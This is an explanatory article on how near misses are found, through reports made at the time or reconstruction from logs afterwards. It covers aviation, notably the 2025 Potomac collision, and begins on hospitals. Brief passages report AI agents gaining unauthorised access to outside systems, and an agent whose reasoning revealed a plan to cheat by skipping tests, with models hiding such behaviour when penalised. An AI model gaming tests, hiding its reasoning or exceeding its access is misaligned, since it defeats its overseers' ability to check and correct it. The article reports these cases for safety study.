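# Near misses in safety-critical and AI systems: reporting at the time and reconstruction afterwards

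## What a near miss is and how one becomes known

A near miss is an event that could have led to a specified harm but did not, either because a safeguard held or by luck. Airlines, hospitals, mines and nuclear plants collect accounts of such events to find dangers before they kill anyone. The practice is still new in artificial intelligence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses comparable to the systems in older high-risk industries.

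A near miss can become known in two ways. In a contemporaneous report, someone who recognises the danger as it arises describes it at the time or soon after. In retrospective reconstruction, someone pieces the event together later from logs, recordings, files and interviews. Investigators find different sets of events with each method and learn different things about the causes.

### Near miss, incident, accident and precursor

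An invented example illustrates all four terms. A regional depot keeps vaccines in a large refrigerator at 5 °C. A contractor left the depot in the winter, and nobody closed his account on the computer that controls the temperature. At 02:10 on 3 March, a stranger logs in with the contractor's password and raises the setting to 25 °C. A mechanical thermostat, independent of the computer, keeps the compressor running, so the vaccines stay cold. The computer writes the login and the new setting to its log, a record that a system produces automatically as it runs, whether or not anyone reads it.

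The open account is a precursor, meaning an event or condition that is part of a known path to an accident. The stranger's entry is an incident, because an unauthorised effect occurred, however small. An accident would be the harm, in this case patients falling ill because their vaccine had spoiled. The events of the night of 3 March were a near miss relative to that harm.

The label therefore depends on which harm one has in mind. For the person responsible for the depot's computers, the harm happened when a stranger got in, but the patients have not been harmed. Similarly, the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank was an incident for the money the thieves got and a near miss for the rest. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) describes how attackers used fraudulent payment messages to try to take nearly one billion US dollars. An employee of Deutsche Bank saw "foundation"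 misspelt as "fandation" and asked about it, which prevented further losses of some $850–870 million.

The same difficulty is greater with AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own through tools such as a browser or a command line. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) discusses agents that went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. People who report security incidents normally assume a malicious attacker and treat the operator of the attacked system as the injured party, whereas safety reporting is meant to protect outsiders from the AI system. If an agent enters another company's server and someone stops it there, that company has had an incident. The agent's developer may call the same event a near miss for something worse, and both descriptions can be right if each names the harm it refers to.

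Published definitions differ on how close an event must come to causing harm. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *Near Miss Management* counts an error as a near miss only if it never reached the patient. *Near-Miss Analysis* (2004), from the Institute of Medicine, the US advisory body on health, also counts errors that reached the patient but did no harm. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), who studied near-miss reporting for the US Department of Defense, allow "few, if any" consequences, so an event that causes a bruise can still count.

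Definitions also differ in how much circumstances would have had to change for harm to occur. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's definition, which the Texas Department of Insurance repeats, refers to a slight shift in time or position. The glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) includes any unplanned event that could have caused a loss under different conditions or in a different environment, which is broad enough to cover almost every malfunction. Some regulators avoid the question by listing the events that count. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which counts any event that triggers a reactor's emergency core cooling, so there is no need to argue about what might have happened next.

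According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, found that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count, and statutes are no more uniform. The OECD itself uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

How a near miss ends affects how likely anyone is to hear of it. According to the Institute of Medicine, near misses in hospitals often end when a staff member notices, understands and corrects a problem that the official barriers failed to stop. Van Steen and colleagues classify near misses in computer security by whether a person or a system averted the harm, and whether they did so by acting or by failing to act. An employee who recognises a fraudulent email and deletes it can report it. An employee who believes the email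 and means to answer it, but goes into a meeting and forgets, doesn't know there is anything to report, even though that attack came closer to succeeding.

### Record, recognition and report

The vaccine depot's computer records the event at 02:10 on 3 March. Suppose nobody reads the log until 12 May, when an engineer preparing to replace the computer sees in it the user account of a man who had left months before and realizes what the new setting would have done without the thermostat. The depot informs the health authority on 20 May.

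Recognition delay is the time from an event until someone recognizes it as a near miss or incident. Reporting delay is the time from recognition until someone tells those affected, a regulator or the public. The table compares the engineer's discovery with a version of the story in which a night guard happens to see the wrong setting on the display.

| | The guard sees the display | The engineer reads the log |
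|---|---|---|
| Event and log entry | 3 March, 02:10 | 3 March, 02:10 |
| Recognition | 3 March, 02:25 | 12 May |
| Report to the health authority | 3 March, 07:00 | 20 May |
| Recognition delay | 15 minutes | 70 days |
| Reporting delay | 4 hours 35 minutes | 8 days |

The log entry is the same in both columns. "Contemporaneous" and "retrospective" therefore describe when someone recognised the danger, and a retrospective reconstruction can use a log that a computer wrote as the event happened. Someone can also read the entry without recognising the danger. If a technician had read the log on 4 March and taken the login for routine maintenance, the recognition delay would still have been 70 days.

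When a near miss takes a long time to recognise, the exposure may also be long. From 3 March to 12 May the setting stood at 25 °C, and one thermostat protected the stock. Van Steen and colleagues cite an IBM figure of 181 days, on average, to discover a data breach and another 60 to resolve it, and they leave open when a late discovery stops being a near miss. The doubt is reasonable, because after half a year an organisation may be unable to establish that no harm occurred. Calling the event a "near miss" may then mean only that nobody has found the damage.

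### The steps of reporting

For a near miss to be reported at the time, someone must notice it, judge it reportable, decide to report it, and pass it to people who review it. It can be lost at any of these steps.

Near misses often go unnoticed at the first step because a safeguard works quietly. Nobody in the depot hears the thermostat working, for example. People also correct errors so routinely that they hardly notice doing it. The Institute of Medicine remarks that health professionals deflect potential harm continually, sometimes subconsciously.

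Deciding whether an event is reportable requires judging what would have happened otherwise. For example, the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's criteria for reporting to a national database depend on the harm an error would likely have caused had it reached the patient. Two pharmacists may judge this differently, and one who considers catching the error part of the job may not see an event at all.

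Fear and effort both affect whether people report a near miss. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, observes that organisations often use the same information to learn and to discipline, which discourages people from disclosing it. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme run by NASA, addresses this by removing identities from reports and giving pilots limited protection from penalties. Some pilots send only a few terse lines, apparently just to get the protection, while others describe in detail a danger that involved no violation, even though they gain nothing by reporting it. Because people choose whether to report, Tamuz adds, a rise or fall in the number of reports does not reliably indicate a change in safety.

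An event can also be lost during review. A mature scheme receives many near-duplicates, and the Institute of Medicine accepts that staff must select the most instructive reports, such as those with a new element or a potentially fatal outcome. The rest stay on file. Even a correct analysis may not reach the people who can act on it. Analysts at the aviation scheme noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s while keeping the prescribed distance. The finding did not reach the responsible officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, who acted only after several accidents.

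### The steps of reconstruction

Reconstruction depends on records kept before the investigation starts, because investigators cannot recover what a system never logged or what someone has since deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of material that an investigator of an AI agent needs: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools that the agent used. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack the sensitive material, such as the agent's written reasoning. Sidhu and colleagues add that a company deploying an AI system may be unable to see all of its users' inputs, and that logging user data raises privacy concerns.

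Nobody can read every log, so an organisation next applies a screening rule, a fixed test that picks out possible near misses for review. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers of AI systems screen in layers. Fast automated classifiers check inputs and outputs as they occur, and slower, more thorough ones check what the fast ones flagged. Providers also periodically review the collected logs for failures that the real-time checks cannot detect.

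A screening rule's positive predictive value is the share of flagged events that review confirms as real, and its sensitivity is the share of real events that it flags. Suppose the depot flags every login to a former employee's account. In a year the rule flags 40 logins, of which 38 are harmless (colleagues finishing a departed person's work) and 2 are intrusions. The positive predictive value is 2/40, or 5 percent. If a third intruder used a current employee's password, the rule missed that intrusion and its sensitivity is 2/3, or about 67 percent. Reviewing the flagged logins is enough to calculate the positive predictive value, but calculating the sensitivity also requires learning of the missed intrusion some other way.

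That other route is often a report from a person. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Near misses are probably even harder to detect automatically. In 2004 the Institute of Medicine noted that computerised detection had worked less well for near misses than for events that injured patients, although it expected electronic prescribing and infusion pumps that keep records to help. This may be because an injury leaves further traces, such as an abnormal blood test, while an averted error may leave none.

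Someone must then review the flagged records, and a tired reviewer with a long queue of false alarms can dismiss a true one. The investigator builds a timeline from the records that pass review. The main weakness of logs is that they record actions but seldom reasons. Van Steen and colleagues recommend asking employees why an email looked suspicious, since the reason may be past experience or a feeling they can barely explain. An AI agent's transcript, the record of one run with its instructions, outputs and actions, sometimes also includes written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues mention an evaluation in which this reasoning revealed an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also report a finding that penalising such reasoning in training can lead models to hide the behaviour, so investigators cannot simply trust the transcript.

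The last step is to estimate what could have followed, in this case how many hours the vaccines would have lasted at 25 °C and how many doses would have gone out before somebody checked. If the reviewer decides that no doses would have gone out, the event is no longer counted as a near miss. A reviewer who already knows the outcome is prone to hindsight and outcome bias.

In practice, reporting and reconstruction contribute to each other. After an aircraft accident, analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System routinely search their database for earlier near accidents in similar conditions, so reports made at the time become material for a reconstruction.

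### Why near misses are studied, and the dispute over Heinrich's ratio

The Institute of Medicine estimates that near misses are 7 to 100 times as frequent as events that harm patients, and a single hospital department may see almost none of the most serious harmful events. The people involved in a near miss are alive to explain what happened, while the crew of a crashed aircraft may not be. They have less reason to conceal it than they would after an accident, when, as Tamuz points out, the struggle over liability can obscure the contributing factors. A near miss also provides information about how somebody or something recovered the situation, which an accident lacks.

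Studying near misses helps prevent accidents only if the two have causes in common. Nana and colleagues write that the Defense Department is interested in near misses partly because it is looking for shared precursors. The assumption that they do share causes, usually called the common-cause hypothesis, goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers have drawn these proportions as a triangle ever since.

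The evidence for the ratio is doubtful. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) compared the first four editions of the book. The first stated that all 330 accidents had the same cause. The second instead called them "similar" and "of the same kind", and the third added that they involved the same person. Neither edition gave new data. A study of over 5,000 cases was first mentioned in the fourth edition, 28 years after the original. At Heinrich's ratio, such a study would need files on more than 4,500 no-injury accidents (300/330 × 5,000), and Manuele doubts that these files ever existed. A co-author of the fifth edition told Manuele that only the earlier editions had been available to work from.

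Readers have also misunderstood "major injury", the top of the triangle. Heinrich used the term for any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner, and most of these were neither deaths nor fractures. The Texas Department of Insurance nevertheless tells employers that there are about 300 near misses for every serious injury or fatality.

Small events almost certainly outnumber large ones, but it is disputed whether reducing the small ones reduces the large ones in proportion. Manuele's evidence against this comes from US workers' compensation claims between 1999 and 2003, when claims above $50,000 fell only about one-fifth as much as claims below $2,000. These figures count against a proportional reduction, but small and large events could still share some causes, and small claims might have fallen partly because workers became less likely to claim for minor injuries.

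Mines offer a better test, because US law obliges them to report listed events even when nobody is hurt. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed more than 25,000 mines over 13 years. Lower-severity events did predict later deaths at the same mine, but whether the effects formed a triangle depended on how one sorted injuries by severity. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, then examined 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 with a model of this form:

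logit P(fatal event in year *t*) = B₀ + B₁ × (near misses in year *t* − 1) + B₂ × log(hours worked in year *t*)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the term for hours worked adjusts for larger mines having more events of every kind. Each additional near miss was associated with 3 percent higher odds of a fatal event in the following year. In the model, ten more would be associated with 34 percent higher odds (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Yorio and colleagues stress that this predictive link does not prove a common cause; a badly run mine could have many near misses and many deaths for separate reasons. The near misses were serious events, including unplanned roof falls, explosions and fires that burned for more than 30 minutes. Manuele similarly allows that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a high energy source is present.

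The same data show how reporting can distort the count. In the year after a fatal event, a mine's reported near misses were 1.67 times as high, while injuries did not change significantly. The death had probably made people more willing to report near misses, though the mines may instead have become more dangerous in a way that injured no additional people.

Few studies directly compare the causes of near misses and accidents. Railway research cited by the Institute of Medicine found that the failures behind near misses were mostly not statistically different from those behind accidents. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, analysed only sixteen French reports. They found support for common causes in the number of factors and the organisational levels involved, but suspected that the factors may interact differently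 in near misses and accidents.

Medication errors that staff catch can have the same causes as those that harm patients, yet be different kinds of error. In a study the Institute of Medicine describes, a lack of knowledge about drugs was an underlying cause of both. But a modest overdose was more likely to do harm than a massive one, because staff were more likely to give it. Records of caught errors will therefore overrepresent obvious errors compared with those that reach patients.

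## Aviation: pilots' reports, flight data and the 2025 Washington collision

US aviation identifies near misses through reports from pilots and controllers and through searches of recorded flight data. The best-known reporting scheme grew out of an airliner crash near Washington in 1974. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, a danger that both reports and data had indicated for years.

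### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 Trans World Airlines Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington National Airport. According to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, strong easterly winds at National forced it to divert to Dulles International Airport. The crew were at 7,000 feet and 44 miles from the airport, on a route without clearly defined minimum altitudes, when they received clearance for the approach to runway 12. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 727-231 N54328, Sunday 1 December 1974*, the cockpit recorder then picked up the captain saying "Eighteen hundred is the bottom" and the first officer saying "Start down". The flight engineer said they were still "out here quite a ways".

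The minimum altitude of 1,800 feet applied only to a part of the approach nearer the airport. The aircraft flew into the western slope of Mount Weather, 25 nautical miles from Dulles, and all 92 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave the crew's early descent as the probable cause in its report, *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975). But the approach chart showed the altitude restrictions poorly, so other crews could make the same mistake.

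According to NASA, the investigators discovered that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had very narrowly avoided crashing at the same place on the same approach. United had recently started a Flight Safety Awareness Program, which encouraged its crews to report anonymously anything they considered a safety problem for the company. The programme was internal to United, although a misleading approach chart endangers every airline that uses the airport.

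The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the crash prompted calls for voluntary, confidential reporting systems. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the scheme to protect the people who report, because the FAA certifies pilots and can take action against them.

### One report through the system

In April 2024 an airline pilot reported a close encounter on the way into Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The text of the pilot's report appears in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report on the 2025 collision. The crew was following the river by sight toward runway 19 when the aircraft's traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued a warning. TCAS exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and gives two levels of warning. A traffic advisory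 tells the pilots that another aircraft is close. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or keep to a certain vertical speed.

In this case the display showed something about 300 feet below, climbing very slowly. The pilot took it for a helicopter but never saw it. The crew adjusted the descent as TCAS instructed, returned to the glide path and landed normally. No controller had mentioned the traffic. The pilot suggested timing the approaches so that airliners and helicopters would not meet.

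Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can all file such a report. They can send it directly to ASRS or submit it through one of two related programmes, the Aviation Safety Action Program for employees of aviation companies or the Air Traffic Safety Action Program for controllers. In both programmes, a committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials decides whether to accept the report. The committee rejects a report if the breach of the rules was deliberate or grossly negligent, or if it appears to involve a crime, drugs or alcohol, or a falsehood. Neither employers nor the FAA can discipline someone on the basis of an accepted report, and federal regulations forbid the FAA to use ASRS reports in enforcement.

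At ASRS, subject specialists first read each report for hazards and alert the organisations concerned to any that are critical. Analysts then merge it with any other reports of the same event, remove identifying details, and code it by type so that others can find it in the public database, which goes back to 1988. ASRS also issues bulletins and notices to the authorities that can investigate a problem, holds monthly teleconferences, publishes newsletters and carries out studies on request. One NASA newsletter listed recent alerts about a faulty autopilot gyroscope in a Boeing 747, ambiguous taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana, and two airliners that came too close in Venezuelan airspace.

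In the April 2024 report, the pilot explained what the crew could not see, what they had not been told and what might prevent a repetition, which a flight recorder does not capture. But such reports cannot establish how often these encounters happen. When the NTSB searched ASRS for close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near Reagan National, it found 33 between 1988 and 2024, fewer than one a year. Airliners' recorders logged 78 resolution advisories caused by helicopters there between 2021 and 2024.

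The NTSB gives several reasons for the difference. Reporting depends on individual judgement, and the criteria for it vary between programmes. Pilots may not know that another aircraft came close, or they may have kept it in sight the whole time and seen nothing worth reporting.

### Flight data and thresholds

Many airlines routinely analyse recorded flight data in programmes called flight operational quality assurance. An analyst sets a limit for a quantity such as altitude or rate of descent, and software screens for flights that went beyond it. Each such case is called an exceedance. The number of exceedances therefore depends on where the analyst sets the limit and on what the analyst counts.

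The FAA used radar data to analyze helicopter tracks near Reagan National. Helicopter Route 4 followed the Potomac opposite the airport, with a ceiling of 200 feet. In the 13 months up to the day after the collision, 17 percent of all recorded positions on the northern part of the route were above the ceiling. But about half the flights (260 of 523) had at least one position above it, so the percentage of positions understates how many crews flew too high at some point.

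Pilots had little reason to report these flights above the altitude limit. An Army standardisation pilot, whose job is to keep flying practice uniform, testified that pilots should hold their altitude to within 100 feet, and that one could reasonably expect an error of 50 or 70 feet not to lead to catastrophe. Many crews may not have known they were too high, because the Army had not told them enough about the permitted errors in their altimeters.

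Recorded data also captured encounters that pilots did not have to report. Between 2021 and 2024, airliners near Reagan National recorded 5,328 traffic advisories caused by helicopters, or 111 a month, in addition to the 78 resolution advisories. PSA Airlines, the regional carrier whose jet was in the collision, required its pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic advisories.

However, TCAS issues no resolution advisories to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, because its designers wanted to limit false alarms during normal landings. An airliner landing on runway 33 crossed the helicopter route well below that height, so a count of resolution advisories would not include an encounter there, however close. Traffic advisories continue to lower altitudes, but about half the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record them.

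As a result, Reagan National looked safer than average on this measure. From February 2020 to February 2025 it had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. It ranked 114th of 257 airports, so a national screening for collision risk based only on this rate would have put other airports first.

Near misses are also hard to distinguish from ordinary manoeuvres in flight data. Position records do not show whether the pilots had each other in sight and had agreed to keep apart by eye, which was then a normal procedure. A radar track can show that a helicopter passed 400 feet below an airliner, but an analyst needs the radio recordings or the crews' accounts to find out whether anyone had lost sight of the other aircraft.

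### The collision of 29 January 2025

The FAA had not designed Route 4 to separate helicopters from airplanes. An airliner on the standard descent to runway 33 would pass about 75 feet above a helicopter flying at 200 feet over the river's eastern shore. The gap was smaller farther out over the water. The published route had no lateral boundary, so the pilots had no defined distance to keep from the bank.

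Controllers therefore relied heavily on visual separation. A controller told a pilot about another aircraft, and once the pilot reported seeing it, the pilot was responsible for avoiding it. This kept traffic moving at a busy airport, but it depended on the pilot identifying the right aircraft.

At about 20:48 on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk was flying south along the river for its pilot's annual evaluation with night vision goggles. American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA, was arriving from Wichita, Kansas. One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although there were enough staff to split the work. He had asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which meant circling over the river.

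The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet when the two aircraft were about 6.5 nautical miles apart, but the word "circling" was missing from the message on the helicopter's recorder. Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark. The instructor in the helicopter said he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet.

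About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked again whether the helicopter crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked the instruction. The instructor again reported the traffic in sight. By then the jet's crew had received a traffic advisory, but the jet was too low for a resolution advisory. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, and all 67 people on board died.

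### The count of earlier encounters

On 11 March 2025 the NTSB published a count of earlier encounters between helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport. Analysts had obtained the count from radar data for October 2021 to December 2024, when there were 944,179 commercial operations. The final report uses three thresholds. The first row of the table includes the events in the two lower rows.

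| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Events | Per month | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile (about 6,080 feet) | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 390.1 | 1.6% |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 | 0.02% |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 | 0.009% |

(The NTSB prints 0.004 percent for the last row, but 85 divided by 944,179 is 0.009 percent.)

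Not all 15,214 events were near misses. A nautical mile is a wide margin around an airport with a helicopter route just across the river, and many of these encounters were probably routine passages under visual separation. The 85 closer events, about one in every 11,000 operations, are more worrying, but even these could include aircraft more than a quarter of a mile apart. The FAA counts an event as a near midair collision if aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or a pilot reports that a collision hazard existed.

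Other analysts used other thresholds. The FAA counted an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet involving helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 from 2018 to early 2025. CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* puts the number for 2024 at 99, or about eight a month. The NTSB complained that without a standard measure of "too close", nobody can compare airports or track the risk over time.

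There was also some confusion about whether the events came from reports or from radar data. FlightGlobal quoted the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying the data came from a voluntary reporting system. She may have meant the programme that supplied the figures, in which airlines share data voluntarily. If there had been 15,214 reports, people would have recognised a danger 15,214 times. But the radar tracks show only where the aircraft were, and in most of these cases the crews may have noticed nothing unusual.

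### What existed before the accident

The evidence was spread across at least ten systems. Several of them fed into ASIAS, an FAA programme in which the non-profit MITRE Corporation pools and analyses safety data from airlines and other members. The table lists what NTSB investigators and their partners found in each system after the accident.

| Record | Who could see it | What it contained near the airport |
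|---|---|---|
| Airline employees' voluntary reports | The airline concerned; ASIAS | 85 close calls with helicopters among 16,116 reports (February 2020 to October 2024) |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA air traffic organisation; ASIAS | 26 among 520 (January 2011 to August 2023) |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA air traffic organisation; ASIAS | 90 among 172,518 (March 2013 to March 2024) |
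| FAA near midair collision database | The public until 2021, then the FAA | 30 events, not all with helicopters (January 1987 to March 2021) |
| ASRS | The public | 33 close calls with helicopters (1988 to 2024) |
| Army near-miss reports | The Army | None (October 2019 to February 2025) |
| Airliners' flight data | The airline concerned; ASIAS | 78 resolution advisories caused by helicopters (2021 to 2024) |
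| TCAS signals received on the ground | FAA air traffic organisation; the public | 366 resolution advisories from all causes (April 2023 to March 2025) |
| ARIA, the FAA's automatic risk screening | FAA air traffic organisation; ASIAS | 874 flagged encounters (June 2022 to May 2025) |
| PDARS, the FAA's flight-track system | FAA air traffic organisation | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet (2018 to early 2025) |

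The 85 employee reports have nothing to do with the 85 close radar encounters. The two numbers happen to be the same.

The NTSB contrasts the roughly 18 pilot reports a year with the 15 resolution advisories a month that ground receivers detected. This comparison makes pilots' reporting look worse than it was, because the receivers detected advisories caused by any aircraft within ten nautical miles. Analysts at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of the 366 cases. Helicopters accounted for 56 of those, and nearly all belonged to police or medical operators. Military helicopters may be underrepresented, since an aircraft that does not broadcast its position is harder to identify later.

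It is fairer to compare the pilots' reports with the advisories that helicopters caused. Pilots filed about 1.5 reports a month on close calls with helicopters, and airliners' recorders logged 1.6 resolution advisories a month. No one has matched the individual events, so the similar rates could be a coincidence. But pilots may have reported many of the encounters that startled them, and the unreported encounters may mostly have been quieter ones, like most of the 111 traffic advisories a month.

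The reports also described many of the causes of the later collision. NTSB staff read 13 ASRS reports from 2010 to 2024 individually. Pilots complained that controllers had not told them about helicopters. Controllers described how hard it was to handle helicopters and airplanes at the same time. A tower supervisor reported a helicopter flying at 800 feet where the limit was 200. One pilot landing on runway 33 wrote that a helicopter pilot had confirmed seeing the airliner and then seemed to turn directly into its path.

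These reports were available to anyone. Within a week of the collision, *Pilots warned of safety concerns at Reagan National Airport for decades* (Christie, 2025) described an ABC News review that found at least 15 reports, going back to 1991, of airplanes and helicopters flying alarmingly close to each other there.

### Why the warnings did not lead to action

In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet had a near miss in the same area as the 2025 collision. Controllers at the tower formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over Interstate 295 and away from the approach to runway 33. Participants told the NTSB that they had raised the idea repeatedly. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay because of security or the continuity of government. The NTSB found no document recording the request or an answer.

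The group tried again with a more modest proposal in 2022. Its members used encounters that ARIA had flagged to identify three places with a higher risk of collision, and asked the FAA to mark them as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. One was the point where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The FAA's charting office declined, explaining that hotspots referred to movements on the ground and that the specification for these charts did not provide for them.

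So the tower recognized the problem quickly, but the officials who could move the route did not do so in the more than eleven years between the near miss and the collision. Pilots who used the route never received the warning on their charts. FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter charts, which might have been a chance to reconsider the proposal, but the agency could not produce records of any review of the Washington chart.

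The FAA had also built a system, ARIA, to find this kind of danger without waiting for a report. ARIA calculates a risk index from the distance between two aircraft, the closest distance they are likely to reach and how fast they are converging. If the index passes a threshold, ARIA sends the encounter to a quality assurance team. It flagged 874 encounters around Reagan National in three years, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision.

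The reviewers judged that none of the alerts showed a near midair collision, which gave the alerts a positive predictive value of zero. But the reviewers mostly looked at whether someone had broken a rule, and visual separation allowed aircraft to pass close together legally. A regional safety manager said that reviewers did not normally search for voluntary reports and had different ideas of what a possible collision was. A reviewer could therefore close a radar alert as compliant without reading a pilot's report of the same event in another system.

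The FAA's other tools did not make up for this. Staff used the PDARS flight tracks mainly to study efficiency and did not routinely count the close encounters in them. In 2022 the FAA introduced a procedure for investigating patterns in the data, but suspended it for revision after three months. ASIAS identified some collision risk near two groups of bridges, based on resolution advisories, but TCAS suppresses these advisories closer to the airport.

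PSA had fewer opportunities to see the pattern. It reviewed ASIAS data every month, but its own data took three to six months to appear there, and it could not see the FAA's radar counts. In its reviews, PSA had flagged Reagan National for problems on the ground, such as runway incursions, but not for helicopters. The pilots' union, which sat on the committees that reviewed airline reports, did not know of a higher collision risk either.

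The Army had almost no information from either method. Defense Department policy required it to monitor flight data, but the department had not funded the programme, so the Army analysed data from its Black Hawks only for maintenance. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. Pilots said in interviews that they felt free to raise safety concerns, but gave no reason for not using the formal systems. The NTSB cites research in which pilots say they do not file reports because of the effort, fear of the consequences and doubt that anything will change.

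Some helicopter pilots could not have reported these events because they did not know about them. TCAS alerts both crews in a conflict if both aircraft have it, but when a helicopter without TCAS sets off an alert in an airliner, only the airliner's crew hears it. The FAA had no established process for informing the other party. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been triggering alerts, so passing on the information might have prevented some encounters.

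Fear may have stopped some FAA staff from reporting problems. A safety specialist who would not talk to investigators until she had retired said that people had failed to report events they were required to report, and that she had been harassed for objecting to unsafe practices. But controllers at the tower said they were comfortable using their voluntary reporting programme, and they had filed about 40 reports a year. The main problem at the tower seems to have been the response to concerns rather than a lack of them.

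The pattern in the mandatory reports was easier to see after the collision. The 90 close calls with helicopters made up about one in 1,900 of those reports, and investigators found them by searching for helicopters at one airport. An analyst in 2024 would not have known to make that search. The working group, however, had named the place before the collision, in 2013 and again in 2022. FAA officials also acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that their air traffic organisation had missed the indicators.

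### The FAA's response

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic around the airport immediately after the collision. In March 2025 the NTSB urged it to close the dangerous part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were using runway 15 or 33, a recommendation based largely on the count of past encounters. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts. The reconstruction had taken six weeks and used data that the FAA already had.

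The FAA then searched for similar dangers elsewhere. An analysis in April 2025 combined flight tracks, TCAS alerts and near midair collision reports for US airports with charted helicopter routes. The analysts looked for busy areas where these routes might conflict with other traffic, using measures such as the direct distance between two aircraft and the time they would take to meet. They proposed action on the most urgent hazards. The analysis left out Reagan National, which was to have a separate review, but in January 2026 the NTSB was not aware that anyone had completed it. The FAA also finished an audit of all its helicopter charts in November 2025 and planned to update them by 29 October 2026.

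The NTSB made 50 recommendations in its final report, several of which concern the weaknesses described above. It asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters, and notify everyone involved in a near miss while the relevant data still exist. It asked the Army to monitor its helicopters' flight data and survey its pilots about what keeps them from reporting. These measures would improve both reporting and reconstruction. Notification would also connect the two, because a pilot who learns of a recorded encounter can still explain it.

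On 18 March 2026 the FAA suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in congested airspace and required controllers to keep them apart by radar. Associated Press' *FAA mandates radar separation for helicopters and planes* (2026) reports that the change affects more than 150 airports, while WTOP News' *‘No more see and avoid’* (2026) gives an estimate of 500 airports and airspaces. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that "years of warning signs were missed".

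NPR's *FAA tightens safety rules for helicopters and planes around major airports* (2026) reports that the FAA based the change partly on its data analysis and partly on two recent near misses. On 27 February a police helicopter turned away from an American Airlines flight landing at San Antonio, and on 2 March another helicopter turned away from a small aircraft approaching Hollywood Burbank Airport in California. The agency acted within 19 days of the San Antonio event, but after the near miss of 2013 it had not changed the route for more than a decade. It probably acted faster this time more because of the 67 deaths in between, which made such an encounter much harder to dismiss, than because of better reporting.

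Close encounters have continued at Reagan National. On 4 August 2026, a passenger jet took off as President Trump's helicopter was approaching the airport. *Investigators look at why a plane was allowed to take off* (WTOP News, 2026) reported that the FAA was investigating by the next day. *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) reported that aircraft were still getting too close together a year and a half after the collision, despite the changes.

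## Hospitals: incident forms, record review and wrong-patient orders

Most US hospitals learn about errors and injuries mainly from voluntary reports, usually forms that nurses or doctors fill in after something goes wrong or nearly does. Researchers can also search patients' records for such events, and some have compared the two methods on the same patients. These comparisons are cleaner than any at Reagan National, where the reports and the flight data covered different years and different kinds of encounter.

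The Global Trigger Tool, the best-known method of searching records, finds patients injured by medical care. The retract-and-reorder rule is more useful for near misses because it searches a hospital's computer logs for orders that a clinician entered for the wrong patient and soon cancelled.

### How the Global Trigger Tool works

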